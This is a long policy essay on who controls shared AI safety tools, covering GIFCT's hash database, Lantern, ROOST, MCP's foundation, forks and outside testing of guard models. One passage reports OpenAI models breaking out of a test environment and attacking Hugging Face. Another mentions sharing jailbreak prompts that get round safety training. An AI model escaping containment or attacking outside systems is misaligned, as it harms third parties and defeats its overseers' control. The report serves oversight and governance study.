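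GIFCT answered parts of the letter. The groups had asked for an independent assessment of human rights risks, and Rasmussen (2021) writes in *HRIA Response Letter* that he commissioned one as GIFCT's director. BSR's *Human Rights Impact Assessment* states that GIFCT paid for the work and BSR kept editorial control. A GIFCT working group made recommendations on transparency in June 2021, though one of its two leaders came from Microsoft, which sits on GIFCT's board (GIFCT Transparency Working Group, 2021).

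The groups had also asked for an outside audit of the material behind the hashes. GIFCT seems to have come closest with a review involving the National Consortium for the Study of Terrorism and Responses to Terrorism (START), a research centre at the University of Maryland. According to GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review*, a working group examined the criteria for adding hashes, and START helped write recommendations that GIFCT would carry out during 2025. Reviewing the criteria is a smaller job than checking whether 408,000 items meet them. The database chapter of the 2025 report does not mention START or list the recommendations, so readers can't tell which ones GIFCT adopted.

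That report does show that members rarely check each other's hashes. Any member can comment on another's hash, but only about 2% of hashes have comments. Most of the comments agree with the label, which is mildly reassuring, though members may not have picked those hashes at random. All four of GIFCT's reasons for removing a hash depend on a member company deciding to remove it. A user who wins an appeal at one platform may therefore get the film back there and lose it again at the next. The company that added the hash may later delete its copy of the film, as privacy law can require. It may then remove the hash too, but if it doesn't, it can no longer check whether the hash belonged there.

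#### A category that keeps growing

At first the database accepted only material linked to groups and people on the UN Security Council's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and ISIS. After Christchurch, GIFCT added footage that attackers made of their own violence. After a review in 2021, it added manifestos and branded propaganda such as PDFs. The database's labels now cover types of behaviour as well as listed groups.

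The wider taxonomy reasonably addresses the letter's complaint that the database seemed to cover only Islamist violence. But it worsens another problem raised in the letter, the lack of an internationally agreed definition of terrorism. When the UN list set the boundary, an outside body decided which groups counted, even if its members had political motives. GIFCT now bases its thresholds on "areas of broad consensus amongst members", with advice from others, so companies have more say in what counts as terrorism.

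The largest category, glorifying terrorist acts, is also the most open to interpretation. About 92% of hashes have a behavioural label, and three-quarters of those labels are for glorification. If each hash has only one such label, glorification accounts for around 70% of the database. A graphic film of an attack is fairly easy to identify, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a song or a portrait of a dead fighter glorifies terrorism.

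#### Government pressure

Governments can use a body like GIFCT to get lawful speech removed worldwide without passing a law or going to court. The groups behind the letter feared this and refused to join GIFCT's new Independent Advisory Committee, partly because governments would also sit on it. In July 2020 they complained that the committee consisted almost entirely of officials and academics, which was partly a result of their refusal to join.

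The committee's present rules address some of this by requiring that governments be in a minority, that the chair come from outside government, and that every government represented belong to the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of states that have promised to protect rights online. But the Operating Board, which the committee is supposed to advise, reviews and updates the committee's membership. The members are volunteers who serve for three years (GIFCT Independent Advisory Committee's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024* (2025)), and they have no vote on the board, so neither governments nor civil society has a formal veto.

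#### An allegation of misuse

In 2022, adult performers who had promoted rivals of the subscription site OnlyFans sued in California. They alleged that people behind OnlyFans had bribed Meta employees to put the performers' material on the terrorist list, so that platforms would suppress their posts. Meta and OnlyFans denied it, and GIFCT said it knew of no evidence. Late that year a federal judge refused to dismiss the case against Meta, but judges at that stage have to assume the allegations are true. No court appears to have found that the scheme took place.

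Even if the allegation is false, the database has few defences against such a scheme. A dishonest employee could add the hash of a harmless photo under a plausible label, and other members would see only the hash and label until the photo appeared on their own sites. Because only 2% of hashes have feedback, the entry might stay there for years. GIFCT could reduce the risk cheaply by letting people check whether their own photos match an entry. It would have to limit the service, or propagandists would use it to find edits that avoid a match.

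### Sharing signals about people

The Tech Coalition, an alliance of technology companies against child sexual exploitation, launched the Lantern programme in 2023. Participating companies share hashes, as well as signals such as email addresses, usernames and keywords that abusers use. If one company bans a man for grooming a child, it can share his username so that other companies can check whether he has an account with them. A signal is meant to start an investigation, not to prove an offence, and each company decides what to do under its own rules. BSR's *Tech Coalition Human Rights Impact Assessment of the Lantern Program* (2023) examined the programme's effects on human rights.

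Lantern can find an abuser whose messages contain no known image, which a list of hashes can't. But its mistakes do more damage, because a wrong hash blocks one film, while a person wrongly flagged could lose their accounts on several services and may never learn why. Lantern at least deals with conduct that is criminal in most countries, although a suspicious username is far weaker evidence than a known image.

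GIFCT is moving in the same direction. Investigators from its member companies concluded in 2025 that hashes were not enough, and GIFCT has written a new confidentiality agreement that lets members share other kinds of signal. GIFCT promises "appropriate guardrails" and consultation with human rights specialists. It will need these safeguards more than Lantern does, because it has no common legal definition of the people it is looking for.

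### What AI developers could take from this

GIFCT already has five members that offer AI services, and Anthropic joined in 2025. The database would do little for a chatbot, because it can recognise a film that has circulated before but not an answer that a model has just written. AI developers could more usefully share jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training, and match reworded versions much as perceptual hashes match edited pictures. They could also share signals about accounts that ask one chatbot after another for help with a nerve agent.

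Joint ownership would protect adopters of such a list from some of what happened to Perspective's users. A company that lost interest could leave without ending the service, and changing the rules would take at least three votes. But adopters could lose their best recourse, which is switching to a rival. A hospital that disliked Jigsaw's scores could try another company's filter. If the largest AI developers all ran the same list, there might be no serious rival, and competition authorities might object for that reason. The founders would then jointly have control in the sense used here, although none would have it alone. Another risk is *capture*, in which some members steer a shared body for their own ends, for instance by listing prompts that embarrass them as well as dangerous ones.

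Adding seats for smaller developers would help only if the founders could not outvote them. Shared AI components would also affect hospitals, patients and schools, and none of them would have a vote on a board like GIFCT's. In a better design, an outside body would define the categories, as the law does for child abuse, and anyone affected could challenge an entry through a single process that applies to every member.

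For many AI harms, though, no outside body has set a definition. Suppose three chatbot companies share signals about drug misuse, and one flags the palliative-care nurse's account because she asks about large doses of morphine. The other two see the flag, check her questions, and find more questions about morphine. If someone accused her of sharing an illegal image, she could ask a court to compare the image with the law. But no statute defines which questions about morphine count as misuse, so she could appeal only to the companies that wrote the category.

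## Can a foundation stop any one developer from taking control?

A foundation, rather than the chatbot companies, could own the shared list and write its categories. Foundations already look after a lot of open-source software, whose licences let anyone use, change and pass on the code. Much of it came from companies that still employ the people who know it best, so the foundations have had to find ways to limit their strongest members.

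ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) is a non-profit that tries to stop any one developer from taking control of shared safety tools. It exists partly because Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned other companies' content for abuse and spam, in 2018. Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025) reports that Twitter cut off Smyte's clients 30 minutes after announcing the deal. One of them was the chat service Discord, which had to build its own tools and later helped to found ROOST.

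### What a charter can limit

Smyte's clients had no copy of its software and no vote on its sale. A foundation can offer some protection through its licences and its charter, which sets out who decides what. The table lists seven common limits.

| Limit | Control points it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Open licence | Code and weights already published | The developer can withhold the next version |
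| Contributors keep their copyright | Code, against a later change of licence | Some licences let anyone close their own copy anyway |
| Foundation owns the name | Name | Companies may sit on the committee that manages it |
| Cap on seats per employer | Maintainers | One employer may still pay for most of the work |
| Board separate from technical committee | Updates and defaults, against pressure from funders | The same companies may sit on both |
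| Public process for changes | Updates, defaults, written policy | People who comment may have no vote |
| Several funders | Money | The funders may all want the same thing |

None of these covers training labels, hosting or the certifying test. A foundation would have to do that work itself, or choose who does it.

For an adopter that already runs a component, the licence matters most. If the hospital runs an openly licensed guard model on its own machine, the foundation's members cannot switch it off, even if they disagree with each other.

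A company that holds the copyright to every contribution can release the next version under a stricter licence. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to connect to outside data and tools, leaves copyright with each contributor, according to its governance document. But MCP's licence, Apache 2.0, already lets any company build a closed product from the code. In a project like this, ownership of the name gives more protection than copyright, because a company can't sell a closed version under the name that buyers trust.

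Someone still has to decide who may use a project's name. Knative, a project for running software in the cloud, gave that job to a separate committee, which at first had representatives from Google, Red Hat/IBM and VMware. Knative's *Governance changes* explains that other vendors can earn a seat through their contributions. A hospital that only uses the software would be unlikely to get one.

Caps on how many seats one organisation can hold work best in large projects. The monitoring tool Prometheus limits each organisation's employees and contractors to two seats on its steering committee, and it counts companies that own each other as one. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation has a template for elections that can enforce such caps, and recommends it for projects with 20 or more maintainers. If a guard model has five maintainers and three work for the same company, a cap of two would mean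 turning away someone the project needs.

A separate board keeps funders at some distance from the engineering. *The Open Source Security Foundation Charter* (2023) sets up this arrangement. The foundation (OpenSSF) raises money under its governing board, each technical project has its own charter, and anyone may take part in a project without being a member.

With a public process for changes, the hospital could have seen the proposal to lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 before it took effect. If someone there had been reading the proposals, the hospital could have objected and described the palliative-care nurse's problem.

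Having several funders makes it easier to cope when one leaves. If four companies each pay a quarter of the budget and one stops, the other three can replace the money by each paying a third more. Perspective's users had no other funders who could make up a shortfall.

### Who runs ROOST

ROOST launched at the Paris AI Action Summit in February 2025, with Google, OpenAI, Discord and the games platform Roblox as its founding companies. Platformer reported initial funding of $27 million. In *Launching ROOST*, the organisation's president, Camille François, puts the figure at $28 million and also names five philanthropic founding partners, including the Knight Foundation and organisations linked to the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. She writes that ROOST "is not a corporate membership organization", which suggests that a company can't get a vote just by paying dues.

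ROOST also builds tools for finding and reporting child abuse images, classifiers for other harms, and consoles for human moderators, but it leaves each platform to write its own content rules, which is one of the most contested decisions. Some components that ROOST supports still reflect their developers' values. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard and chose the judgments it learned from.

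In June 2026, ROOST's *Meet Our Team* listed ten directors. Two worked for founding companies: board co-chair Clint Smith of Discord and Vincent Courson of Google. Three of the eight members of the technical design committee also worked for founding companies: committee co-chair Naren Koneru of Roblox, Hailey Elizabeth of Discord, and Sam Toizer of OpenAI.

If each person has one vote, neither the two directors nor the three committee members can pass a decision on their own. A two-thirds rule would require six of the committee's eight votes, so the three members could block a decision by voting together. The two directors couldn't block one under either that rule or a simple majority.

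The count depends on what qualifies as a tie. Mozilla and GitHub were launch partners of ROOST, and each has someone in one of these seats. In the launch letter, François also thanks Audrey Tang, now a director, among the people at Project Liberty Institute, a founding partner. Including these three people brings the totals to four of ten directors and four of eight committee members. Everyone counted probably doesn't form a single bloc, since Mozilla and Google often want different things.

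The count also doesn't show how people got their seats. François writes in *ROOST Welcomes Inaugural Board of Directors to Guide Mission and Long-Term Governance* that the board will anchor the organisation's independence, but doesn't say who appoints directors, how long they serve or who can remove them. The team page has no bylaws either. At least one seat on the technical committee may belong to a company, because the launch letter announced that "Roblox will be co-chairing" the committee before a Roblox engineer took the position. If Roblox can choose his replacement, that seat is less independent than one the committee fills by election.

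A list of names also doesn't show the terms of the funding. The launch letter doesn't break down the $28 million by donor or mention any conditions. If ROOST spent $7 million a year, the money would run out around the start of 2029, and whoever offered to renew it would have a good deal of influence, with or without a seat. ROOST could answer most of these questions by publishing its bylaws and a list of what each funder gave, for how long and on what conditions.

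On the available evidence, no single founder could outvote the rest of ROOST. This is better than the arrangement at GIFCT, where technology companies hold every board vote. But the two-in-ten figure may understate the founders' combined influence over the tools.

### What changed when Anthropic gave away MCP

In December 2025, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is a "directed fund" within the Linux Foundation, meaning a pool of money with its own board and charter. MCP isn't a safety component, but the people who define the protocol influence what a safety check can inspect. For example, when the hospital's assistant writes to a patient's record, its tool call could travel over MCP. MCP is also widely used, with more than 400 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with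 it, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

The Linux Foundation now holds the trademarks, and it told The Stack that "no single member can steer things unilaterally". This seems right for the governing board, where eight companies (AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) each have a guaranteed seat that costs $350,000. The board decides the budget and which new projects to accept, and leaves technical decisions to the projects.

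Even so, the structure favours the eight top-tier members. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists no more top-tier places for sale. Gold members pay $200,000 and can nominate someone for a shared seat. The Stack counted 18 Gold members at launch. At list prices, they would pay $3.6 million in total, compared with $2.8 million from the eight. Non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free but get no vote. The technical committee that reviews proposed projects has one representative from each of the eight companies, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, although anyone may watch its meetings.

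Anthropic's transfer of MCP barely changed who makes decisions about the protocol. The Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement said, "For MCP little changes," and the existing maintainers stayed. Two lead maintainers can veto any decision and can appoint or remove the core maintainers below them. One is Den Delimarsky, an Anthropic employee whose promotion the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog announced in April. The other is David Soria Parra, who co-invented the protocol at Anthropic. If he still works there, two Anthropic employees have the final say on MCP.

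Other companies are well represented among the core maintainers, who rank below the lead maintainers. Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* (2026) introduced one core maintainer each from Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, and the group also includes an employee each from AWS and OpenAI. Any three of its eight members could block a change to the governance rules, which needs two-thirds of the votes. But only a lead maintainer can propose such a change, so the others couldn't abolish the leads' veto unless a lead proposed it. The leads could also remove people who opposed them, though they would have to explain why in public. The Linux Foundation's legal entity for such projects also limits the leads, because it has to approve any change to the rules.

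The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives maintainer seats to individuals, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization", in the words of its original governance proposal. A company therefore can't claim a vacant seat. But a project that ignores employers can't limit how many of its maintainers work for the same company. Maintainers also keep their seats when they change jobs, so the balance between companies can shift without a vote.

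There is a good case for leaving experienced people in charge, because a protocol needs consistent decisions and a committee of rivals might add every feature that any member wanted. The veto may also be weaker than it looks, since Google, Microsoft, AWS and OpenAI together have more than enough money and engineers to fork an Apache-licensed protocol. A hospital lacks those resources, so its protection depends on those companies objecting to the same things it does.

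### An alliance that some developers avoided

Nvidia moved its project to a foundation much sooner. On 27 July 2026, it launched the Open Secure AI Alliance with nearly 40 technology companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and SAP, to build open tools for securing AI systems. Eight days later, Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* reported more than 120 members. The alliance became a Linux Foundation project on 2 September. Virtualization & Cloud Review (2026) lists guardrails, permissions and isolation among the parts of an AI system that the alliance covers.

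Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Is Missing Some Big Names* noted that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI were absent from the launch. According to The Stack, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company decided to stay out because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models into weapons. He called instead for mandatory safety testing of all models.

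Better voting rules wouldn't answer that objection, because it concerns the alliance's purpose. Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* calls open models and weights "foundational to secure AI". It also argues that open models extend competition beyond model developers to chips, applications and services. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models of every kind, so it benefits if more companies run them, whoever holds the votes. The new host wasn't neutral on this question either, because it had endorsed the alliance's aims on the first day in Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026).

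The alliance's first big proposal is an incident exchange called SAFE (Shared AI Findings Exchange). Organisations would report failures and near misses in confidence, SAFE would warn anyone affected, and analysts would look for safeguards that keep failing in the same way. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat, among others, wrote the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares SAFE to NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Pilots can be frank with NASA partly because NASA isn't the regulator that could punish them. If vendors ran SAFE, it would have to persuade companies to describe their failures to competitors.

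The proposal recommends independent governance for SAFE so that "no single vendor or industry segment controls its findings". Independence matters more here than it would for a simple archive of incidents, because SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules, recommended settings and machine-readable policies. Whoever ran it could then influence several control points in other people's systems. Because the reports would be confidential, outsiders might find it hard to tell whether a recommended rule reflected the evidence or suited a particular vendor.

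SAFE would also have less information without the largest developers. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face could describe what happened on its own servers, but OpenAI had the models' instructions and the design of the test. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model to fight off the attack because safety filters made American models less useful. An exchange could collect cases like this, where filters hinder legitimate users, but it would do little good unless the makers of those filters took part.

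### Non-profit and state stewards

A handover can keep a tool running when its owner no longer wants to run it. In 2022, Meta transferred Dynabench to MLCommons, so the tool no longer depended on Meta's budget. On Dynabench, people write new examples that try to fool a model, so the test gets harder as models improve. But MLCommons is a consortium of companies and researchers that Meta helped to found, and many of its members sell the systems it tests. For a benchmark, this conflict of interest probably matters more than who pays for the servers.

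A state body avoids that conflict because it sells no models. Since 2024, the UK AI Security Institute has published Inspect, a framework for building and running tests of AI models, under a permissive licence. No AI developer sits on a board that decides what Inspect does. But a minister can change a state body's priorities. In February 2025, the government changed the institute's name from the AI Safety Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A hospital worried about biased filters would have lost a possible ally, although it could have kept using Inspect and written its own bias tests.

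### The fork as a last resort

If a charter fails or never existed, adopters of open software can fork the software. OpenTofu and Valkey, two of the best-known recent forks, both began after a company changed the original software's licence.

HashiCorp owned Terraform, a tool that sets up cloud servers from written descriptions. On 10 August 2023, it announced that Terraform would move from an open licence to the Business Source License, which restricts competing products. Companies that had built businesses on Terraform asked HashiCorp to reverse the decision. When that failed, they forked the last openly licensed version, and the fork joined the Linux Foundation as OpenTofu a little over a month after the announcement, according to TechTarget's *Linux Foundation ups ante on HashiCorp, hosts Terraform fork*.

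Those companies also paid for it. According to OpenTofu, Spacelift and env0 each promised to fund five full-time engineers for at least five years, and Scalr promised three. With other pledges, the Linux Foundation counted at least 18 engineers. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, 18 would cost $18 million over five years, about two-thirds of what ROOST raised for all its tools. env0 claimed that HashiCorp had effectively kept about five engineers on Terraform in the previous two years. As a competitor, env0 had a reason to give a low figure, but it invited readers to check the public record of changes.

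Switching was fairly easy because OpenTofu could directly replace Terraform and worked with the same add-ons. The Linux Foundation's *OpenTofu Announces General Availability* (2024) dates the first stable release to 10 January 2024, five months after HashiCorp's announcement. Until then, adopters could stay on the last open version of Terraform.

Valkey was set up even faster. In March 2024, Redis changed the licence of its database, also called Redis, which many websites use to fetch data quickly. RedMonk, a firm of industry analysts, writes that the Linux Foundation announced Valkey eight days later as a fork backed by AWS, Google and Oracle. In RedMonk's view, most forks fail, largely because they don't attract enough participants quickly enough. Valkey had an advantage here because employees of 12 other companies had been contributing to Redis before the change, according to *The New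 Dynamics of Open Source* (2024).

Many adopters could get Valkey from suppliers they already had. Most Linux distributions offered it as a standard package within the year, and AWS, Google Cloud and others ran it as a hosted service, as Valkey's *2024* describes. Percona's *Valkey Emerges as Leading Open Source Alternative to Redis After Relicensing Row* reports that 75% of the Redis users it surveyed were testing, considering or already using the fork. That figure includes people who were only considering it, and Percona is one of Valkey's backers. AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports more than 100 million downloads of one packaged version by 2026, but automated systems may download the same package many times, so downloads are a poor measure of the number of adopters.

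The fork may have helped even people who stayed with Redis. RedMonk notes that Redis returned to an open-source licence a little over a year after the change, though the new licence has stricter conditions than the original. The timing suggests that competition from Valkey played a part.

But AWS gained influence over the fork. Valkey's *Leadership* lists nine steering committee members. Three of them, including the chair, work for AWS, and no other employer has more than one. Prometheus's cap would not allow a third member from the same employer. The licence still lets anyone copy the code, so AWS doesn't control Valkey the way Redis controlled its own database. But an adopter that rents Valkey from AWS still depends on AWS for hosting and updates.

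*The New Dynamics of Open Source* concludes that a fork can succeed with few or none of the original contributors, and cites OpenTofu as an example. It studied only three forks, all of products that large companies or groups of start-ups needed for their businesses. A filter for hospital chatbots may have thousands of users but none who would lose enough money to justify paying 18 engineers to maintain a fork.

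#### Forking a guard model

With ordinary software, a team that has the source code can change it and build a new version. A trained model has no source code in that sense. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, lists what determines how a model behaves:

- the training code
- the training data
- the settings chosen before training, such as how strongly each example changes the weights
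- the random numbers drawn during training
- the software tools and their exact versions
- the hardware
- the weights that result from all of these

Someone with only some of these can't rebuild the model, or even check that the published weights came from the process the developer describes. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires the code, the weights and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system. But a substantially equivalent guard model could still block different questions from the original. If the morphine question scores 0.7 in the original and 0.82 in the rebuilt version, only the rebuilt version blocks it at the hospital's threshold of 0.8.

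The hospital can instead start its fork from a copy of the published weights and train it further on new examples. The hospital needs a licence that allows changes to the guard model and to any larger model it is built on. It also needs the policy and labelling instructions, computers for training, and tests that show what the change has broken. The effects of retraining are often harder to predict than those of correcting one rule in a program. Retraining a guard model to allow questions about morphine, for example, may also make it more lenient towards questions about other drugs.

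The new examples are likely to be the most expensive part. Suppose a group of hospitals collects 10,000 questions about opioids and pays three clinicians to label each one. At a minute per label, the work takes 500 hours, and it fixes only one category until people find new ways around the filter.

Sharing the original training data would help, but a developer may not be allowed to. The data might contain patients' messages or copyrighted text, and a filter for child abuse images is trained on files that are illegal to pass on. Anyone forking such a filter might need the cooperation of one of the few organisations with legal access to the material.

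To prepare for a possible fork, a foundation could store the weights, training code, labelling rules and tests for each release, and have a second team retrain the model once a year. That team would find out which materials were missing while the original developer was still willing to answer questions.

### Influence that needs no seat

A charter's limits apply to people who vote, but a company can also gain influence by paying the people who do the work, running the servers or buying the firm that runs them. After giving MCP away, Anthropic promised to keep investing in its development and to "maintain core infrastructure". This support benefits users, but Anthropic could withdraw it. If most maintainers work for one company and it moves them to another project, a foundation might still own the name and licence but have almost nobody to write the next version.

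Donations can raise a similar question about control at the Apache Software Foundation, even though its members are individuals and not companies. The foundation started a Responsible AI Initiative in April 2026. Khudairi (2026) reports in *What the ASF Responsible AI Initiative Has Built So Far* that Apache teams used models from Anthropic's Project Glasswing to scan 230 code repositories for security flaws in three days. Volunteers could hardly have done that by hand. But if the projects come to rely on these scans, the company that donates the models could end them or change what they detect without a vote. Apache seems aware of this problem, because the initiative is writing guidelines for governing donated money and computing time.

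Buying a company can be the quickest way to gain influence. In 2025, the security firm Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, which made tools for scanning models and filtering their inputs and outputs, and another security firm, Check Point, bought the guardrail maker Lakera. Such a purchase doesn't have to end like Smyte's, and a small supplier may need a richer owner to survive. Any open-source code the supplier has already released stays available. But the new owner decides who works on the code, whether the best detection goes only into the paid version, and how long a hosted service keeps running.

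Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face concerns far more adopters. In September 2026, The Next Web reported that Nvidia had confirmed the $12.93 billion deal and promised to leave Hugging Face open. Many institutions download open-weight guard models from Hugging Face, including some made by Nvidia's competitors. An owner could change the terms of access, promote its own guards in the search results or stop hosting a rival's. Nothing suggests that Nvidia plans to do any of this, and it has a commercial reason not to, since people who run open models buy chips. But a promise to stay open is more reliable if someone outside the company can enforce it, for instance through a contract with a foundation that holds a second copy of the files.

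The deal also affects SAFE, because Nvidia and Hugging Face both helped to write its draft and would no longer be independent of each other under one owner. A rule like Prometheus's would count them as one organisation. If SAFE counted them separately, Nvidia could gain a second vote by buying a company that already had one.

Adopters can protect themselves from a change of host fairly easily. The hospital can download the weights of its guard model, save a copy of the licence and record a hash of each file so it can later check that nobody has altered them. This takes an afternoon and some disk space. The copy will still run if Hugging Face closes, but it won't receive later repairs.

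## Does publishing a component let outsiders check it?

A saved copy of the weights keeps the hospital's guard model running whatever happens to the supplier, but it may not let a patients' group or a regulator find out how the model treats people. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* described the release of gpt-oss-safeguard as "granting everyone the access to study a moderation model" that important products already use.

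Outsiders can study a published component closely related to OpenAI's filter, but not the filter itself or the policy it currently applies. OpenAI has kept the filter, Safety Reasoner, private, and says it often launches a product with strict policies and adjusts them later.

### What each published part reveals

A steward can publish any of six things without publishing the others.

- Source code shows the order of the checks and what happens when one fails, for instance whether an unreadable verdict blocks the message. In a rule engine it also shows the rules. It doesn't show what a guard model has learned.
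- Weights let anyone run the model on any text and repeat the run years later. They don't explain a score, or prove that a hosted service uses the same version.
- Training data and labels show which examples people marked as harmful. An outsider could see that labellers had treated opioid questions as drug misuse. The data don't settle how the model will treat a question unlike any of the examples.
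- A written policy shows what the component is supposed to do, so people can object to it. Whether the component does it remains unknown.
- The thresholds in use show how cautious an adopter has chosen to be. They mean little without the scores that typical messages receive.
- Decision logs show what the component did, such as how many morphine questions it blocked last month. They also contain patients' words, so a hospital can rarely publish them in full.

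The table applies this list to three current components.

| Part | gpt-oss-safeguard (open-weight guard model) | OpenAI's moderation service (closed) | GIFCT's hash-sharing database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code | Code to run it, but not the training code | No | Meta has published hashing software; only members can use the database |
| Weights | Yes | No | None, since it is a list and not a model |
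| Training data and labels | No | A general description | No access to the files behind the hashes |
| Written policy | The adopter writes it | Thirteen short category definitions | Categories and criteria for adding a hash |
| Thresholds in use | Each adopter decides | No | No; each member decides how to act on a match |
| Decision logs | Each adopter keeps its own, if any | Each caller sees only its own results | Totals by category, but no record of removals |

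Outsiders mostly get summaries of the closed service. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes the training data only broadly, as coming from the public internet, partners, users and paid trainers. In its accuracy figures, which date from September 2024, the service scored 0.950 for sexual content and 0.637 for threatening harassment, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI says accuracy improved across forty languages, but the document gives no figure for any of them. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the service's manual, doesn't state the score at which the service flags a message. It warns that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model, so adopters who rely on the scores may have to recalibrate.

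OpenAI published more about gpt-oss-safeguard, though not always what an adopter needs. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) compares the model's performance across languages using exam questions asked in a chat. At the highest reasoning effort, the larger version answered 85.3% correctly in Spanish and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI notes that this doesn't directly measure how well the model filters content. A Yoruba speaker could test the filtering of both gpt-oss-safeguard and OpenAI's closed service, which is free to use. She could later repeat the test on the same open weights, but not on the same version of the closed service once OpenAI had changed it.

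### Why a guard model has to be tested

In a rule engine, "hold any payment above 1,000 euros" is a line of code, and anyone who can read it knows without testing that a payment of 1,001 euros will be held. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model consists of about 20 billion numbers. No single one stands for morphine, for example, and each verdict depends on billions of them together. Researchers can link some patterns inside a model to particular concepts, but nobody can yet turn a guard model's weights into a complete list of what it will block, so people have to test it with questions about opioids to learn how it treats them.

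A guard's explanation of its verdict may be invented, as OpenAI warns about its own model, so it may not be a reliable shortcut for outsiders checking the guard. Li and colleagues designed their guard to name the clause that a message broke, which at least gives an auditor something to check. Before naming the clause, the guard reasons in ten steps of numbers that nobody can read, and it runs about 11 times faster than a similar model that writes out its reasoning. If written reasoning is unreliable, an auditor may lose less from its absence than it seems.

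Outsiders can also test closed services, to a limited extent. In 2024, for the audit *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann and colleagues sent labelled posts to five of them, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts about each group. On a partly machine-written set, Google's text moderation service flagged 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hateful posts in the same set. But it scored a hateful post higher than a harmless one about 83% of the time, which suggests a lower threshold would have caught many more hateful posts.

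An adopter could act on that finding the same day. But the team could see only the replies, and four of the five developers didn't disclose what type of model they used. For two of the services, one experiment also took two weeks of continuous requests.

#### What makes a test useful

Testers need to name the exact version of the model they used, because scores can change, as Perspective's did. They should also record the threshold and any other settings.

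She should also state the policy and check that the model follows it. *PolicyShiftGuard* tests this by showing a guard the same image under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counting the pair as correct only if both verdicts are right. A guard that always answered "safe" would get half the verdicts right but none of the pairs.

Results should be reported separately for each language and group, because an average can hide a filter that barely works for some people. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) compared guards in eleven languages on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Three guard models scored 0.73, 0.84 and 0.87 in English, but each fell to 0.54 in its weakest language. The smallest also flagged about 65% of counter-speech (replies that challenge hatred). The test is somewhat unfair to these models because their developers built them to judge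 requests to chatbots, not hate speech, but an adopter who saw only the English scores would still not have known about the weaker results in other languages.

Outsiders can find a gap in a filter's performance more easily than they can explain it. *Not Safe for All* (2026) reports that safety filters for image generators reacted to features of English dialects instead of to what the prompt asked for. Unfamiliar spelling might have caused this, so the researchers tested a comparable amount of typing errors as a control and concluded that the dialects themselves mattered. They then varied the training data. Accuracy for the worst-treated dialect fell sharply when the data contained only standard American English, and a balanced mix restored it. Indian English, however, showed almost no gap. Only Jigsaw could have run the training experiment on Perspective.

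The number of cases also matters. If a guard is right on 27 of 30 English cases and 24 of 30 Farsi cases, the difference could easily be luck. The same percentages on 1,000 cases in each language would be hard to attribute to luck. Even a large number of sentences can mislead if many come from the same few texts. For this reason, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026), an audit of how often filters and guards flag sentences about different identity groups, calculates its uncertainty by document even though it uses 308,308 sentences.

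### Mozilla.ai's tests with asylum seekers' questions

Mozilla.ai has tried this kind of testing in a field where general safety categories are of little use. A chatbot that tells a political refugee to contact her country's embassy has said nothing violent or illegal, but the advice could lead to her arrest or deportation.

For *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani wrote 30 questions in English that asylum seekers or the officers who interview them might ask, and translated the questions into Farsi. Three chatbots answered all 60. Three guards then judged each answer against a policy written for this use, once with the policy in English and once in Farsi. The two versions of the policy meant the same thing, so the verdicts should have matched.

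The guard Glider scores answers from 0 to 4, and its two scores differed by at least two points in 78 of 180 cases (43%). FlowJudge scores them from 1 to 5, and its two scores differed by that much in 3 of 180 cases. A guard built on GPT-5-nano gives only a pass or a fail, and its verdict changed in about 15% of cases.

FlowJudge's consistency is less impressive because it gave nearly everything a high score. It rated Mistral Small's Farsi answers 1.18 points above the human rating and its English answers 0.43 points above. The guards also fabricated information. Glider criticised an answer for misusing names that did not appear in it, and guards that could not look up a law or an address confidently judged whether it was correct.

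The test has limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The human ratings came from one person, who was also an author. Glider and FlowJudge each ran once, so some of Glider's 43% may be variation that would also appear in a rerun in the same language. But the team published its questions, policies, code and results, so another group could repeat the test or add a language.

The next step was to give a guard access to tools such as web search. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) reports on a session held in Montreal that June at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The session drew on a larger set of 120 scenario pairs in English, Farsi, Arabic, Sorani Kurdish and Pashto, which native speakers had scored on six criteria. Thirty-five participants chose scenarios and policies and compared a guard that had tools with one that didn't.

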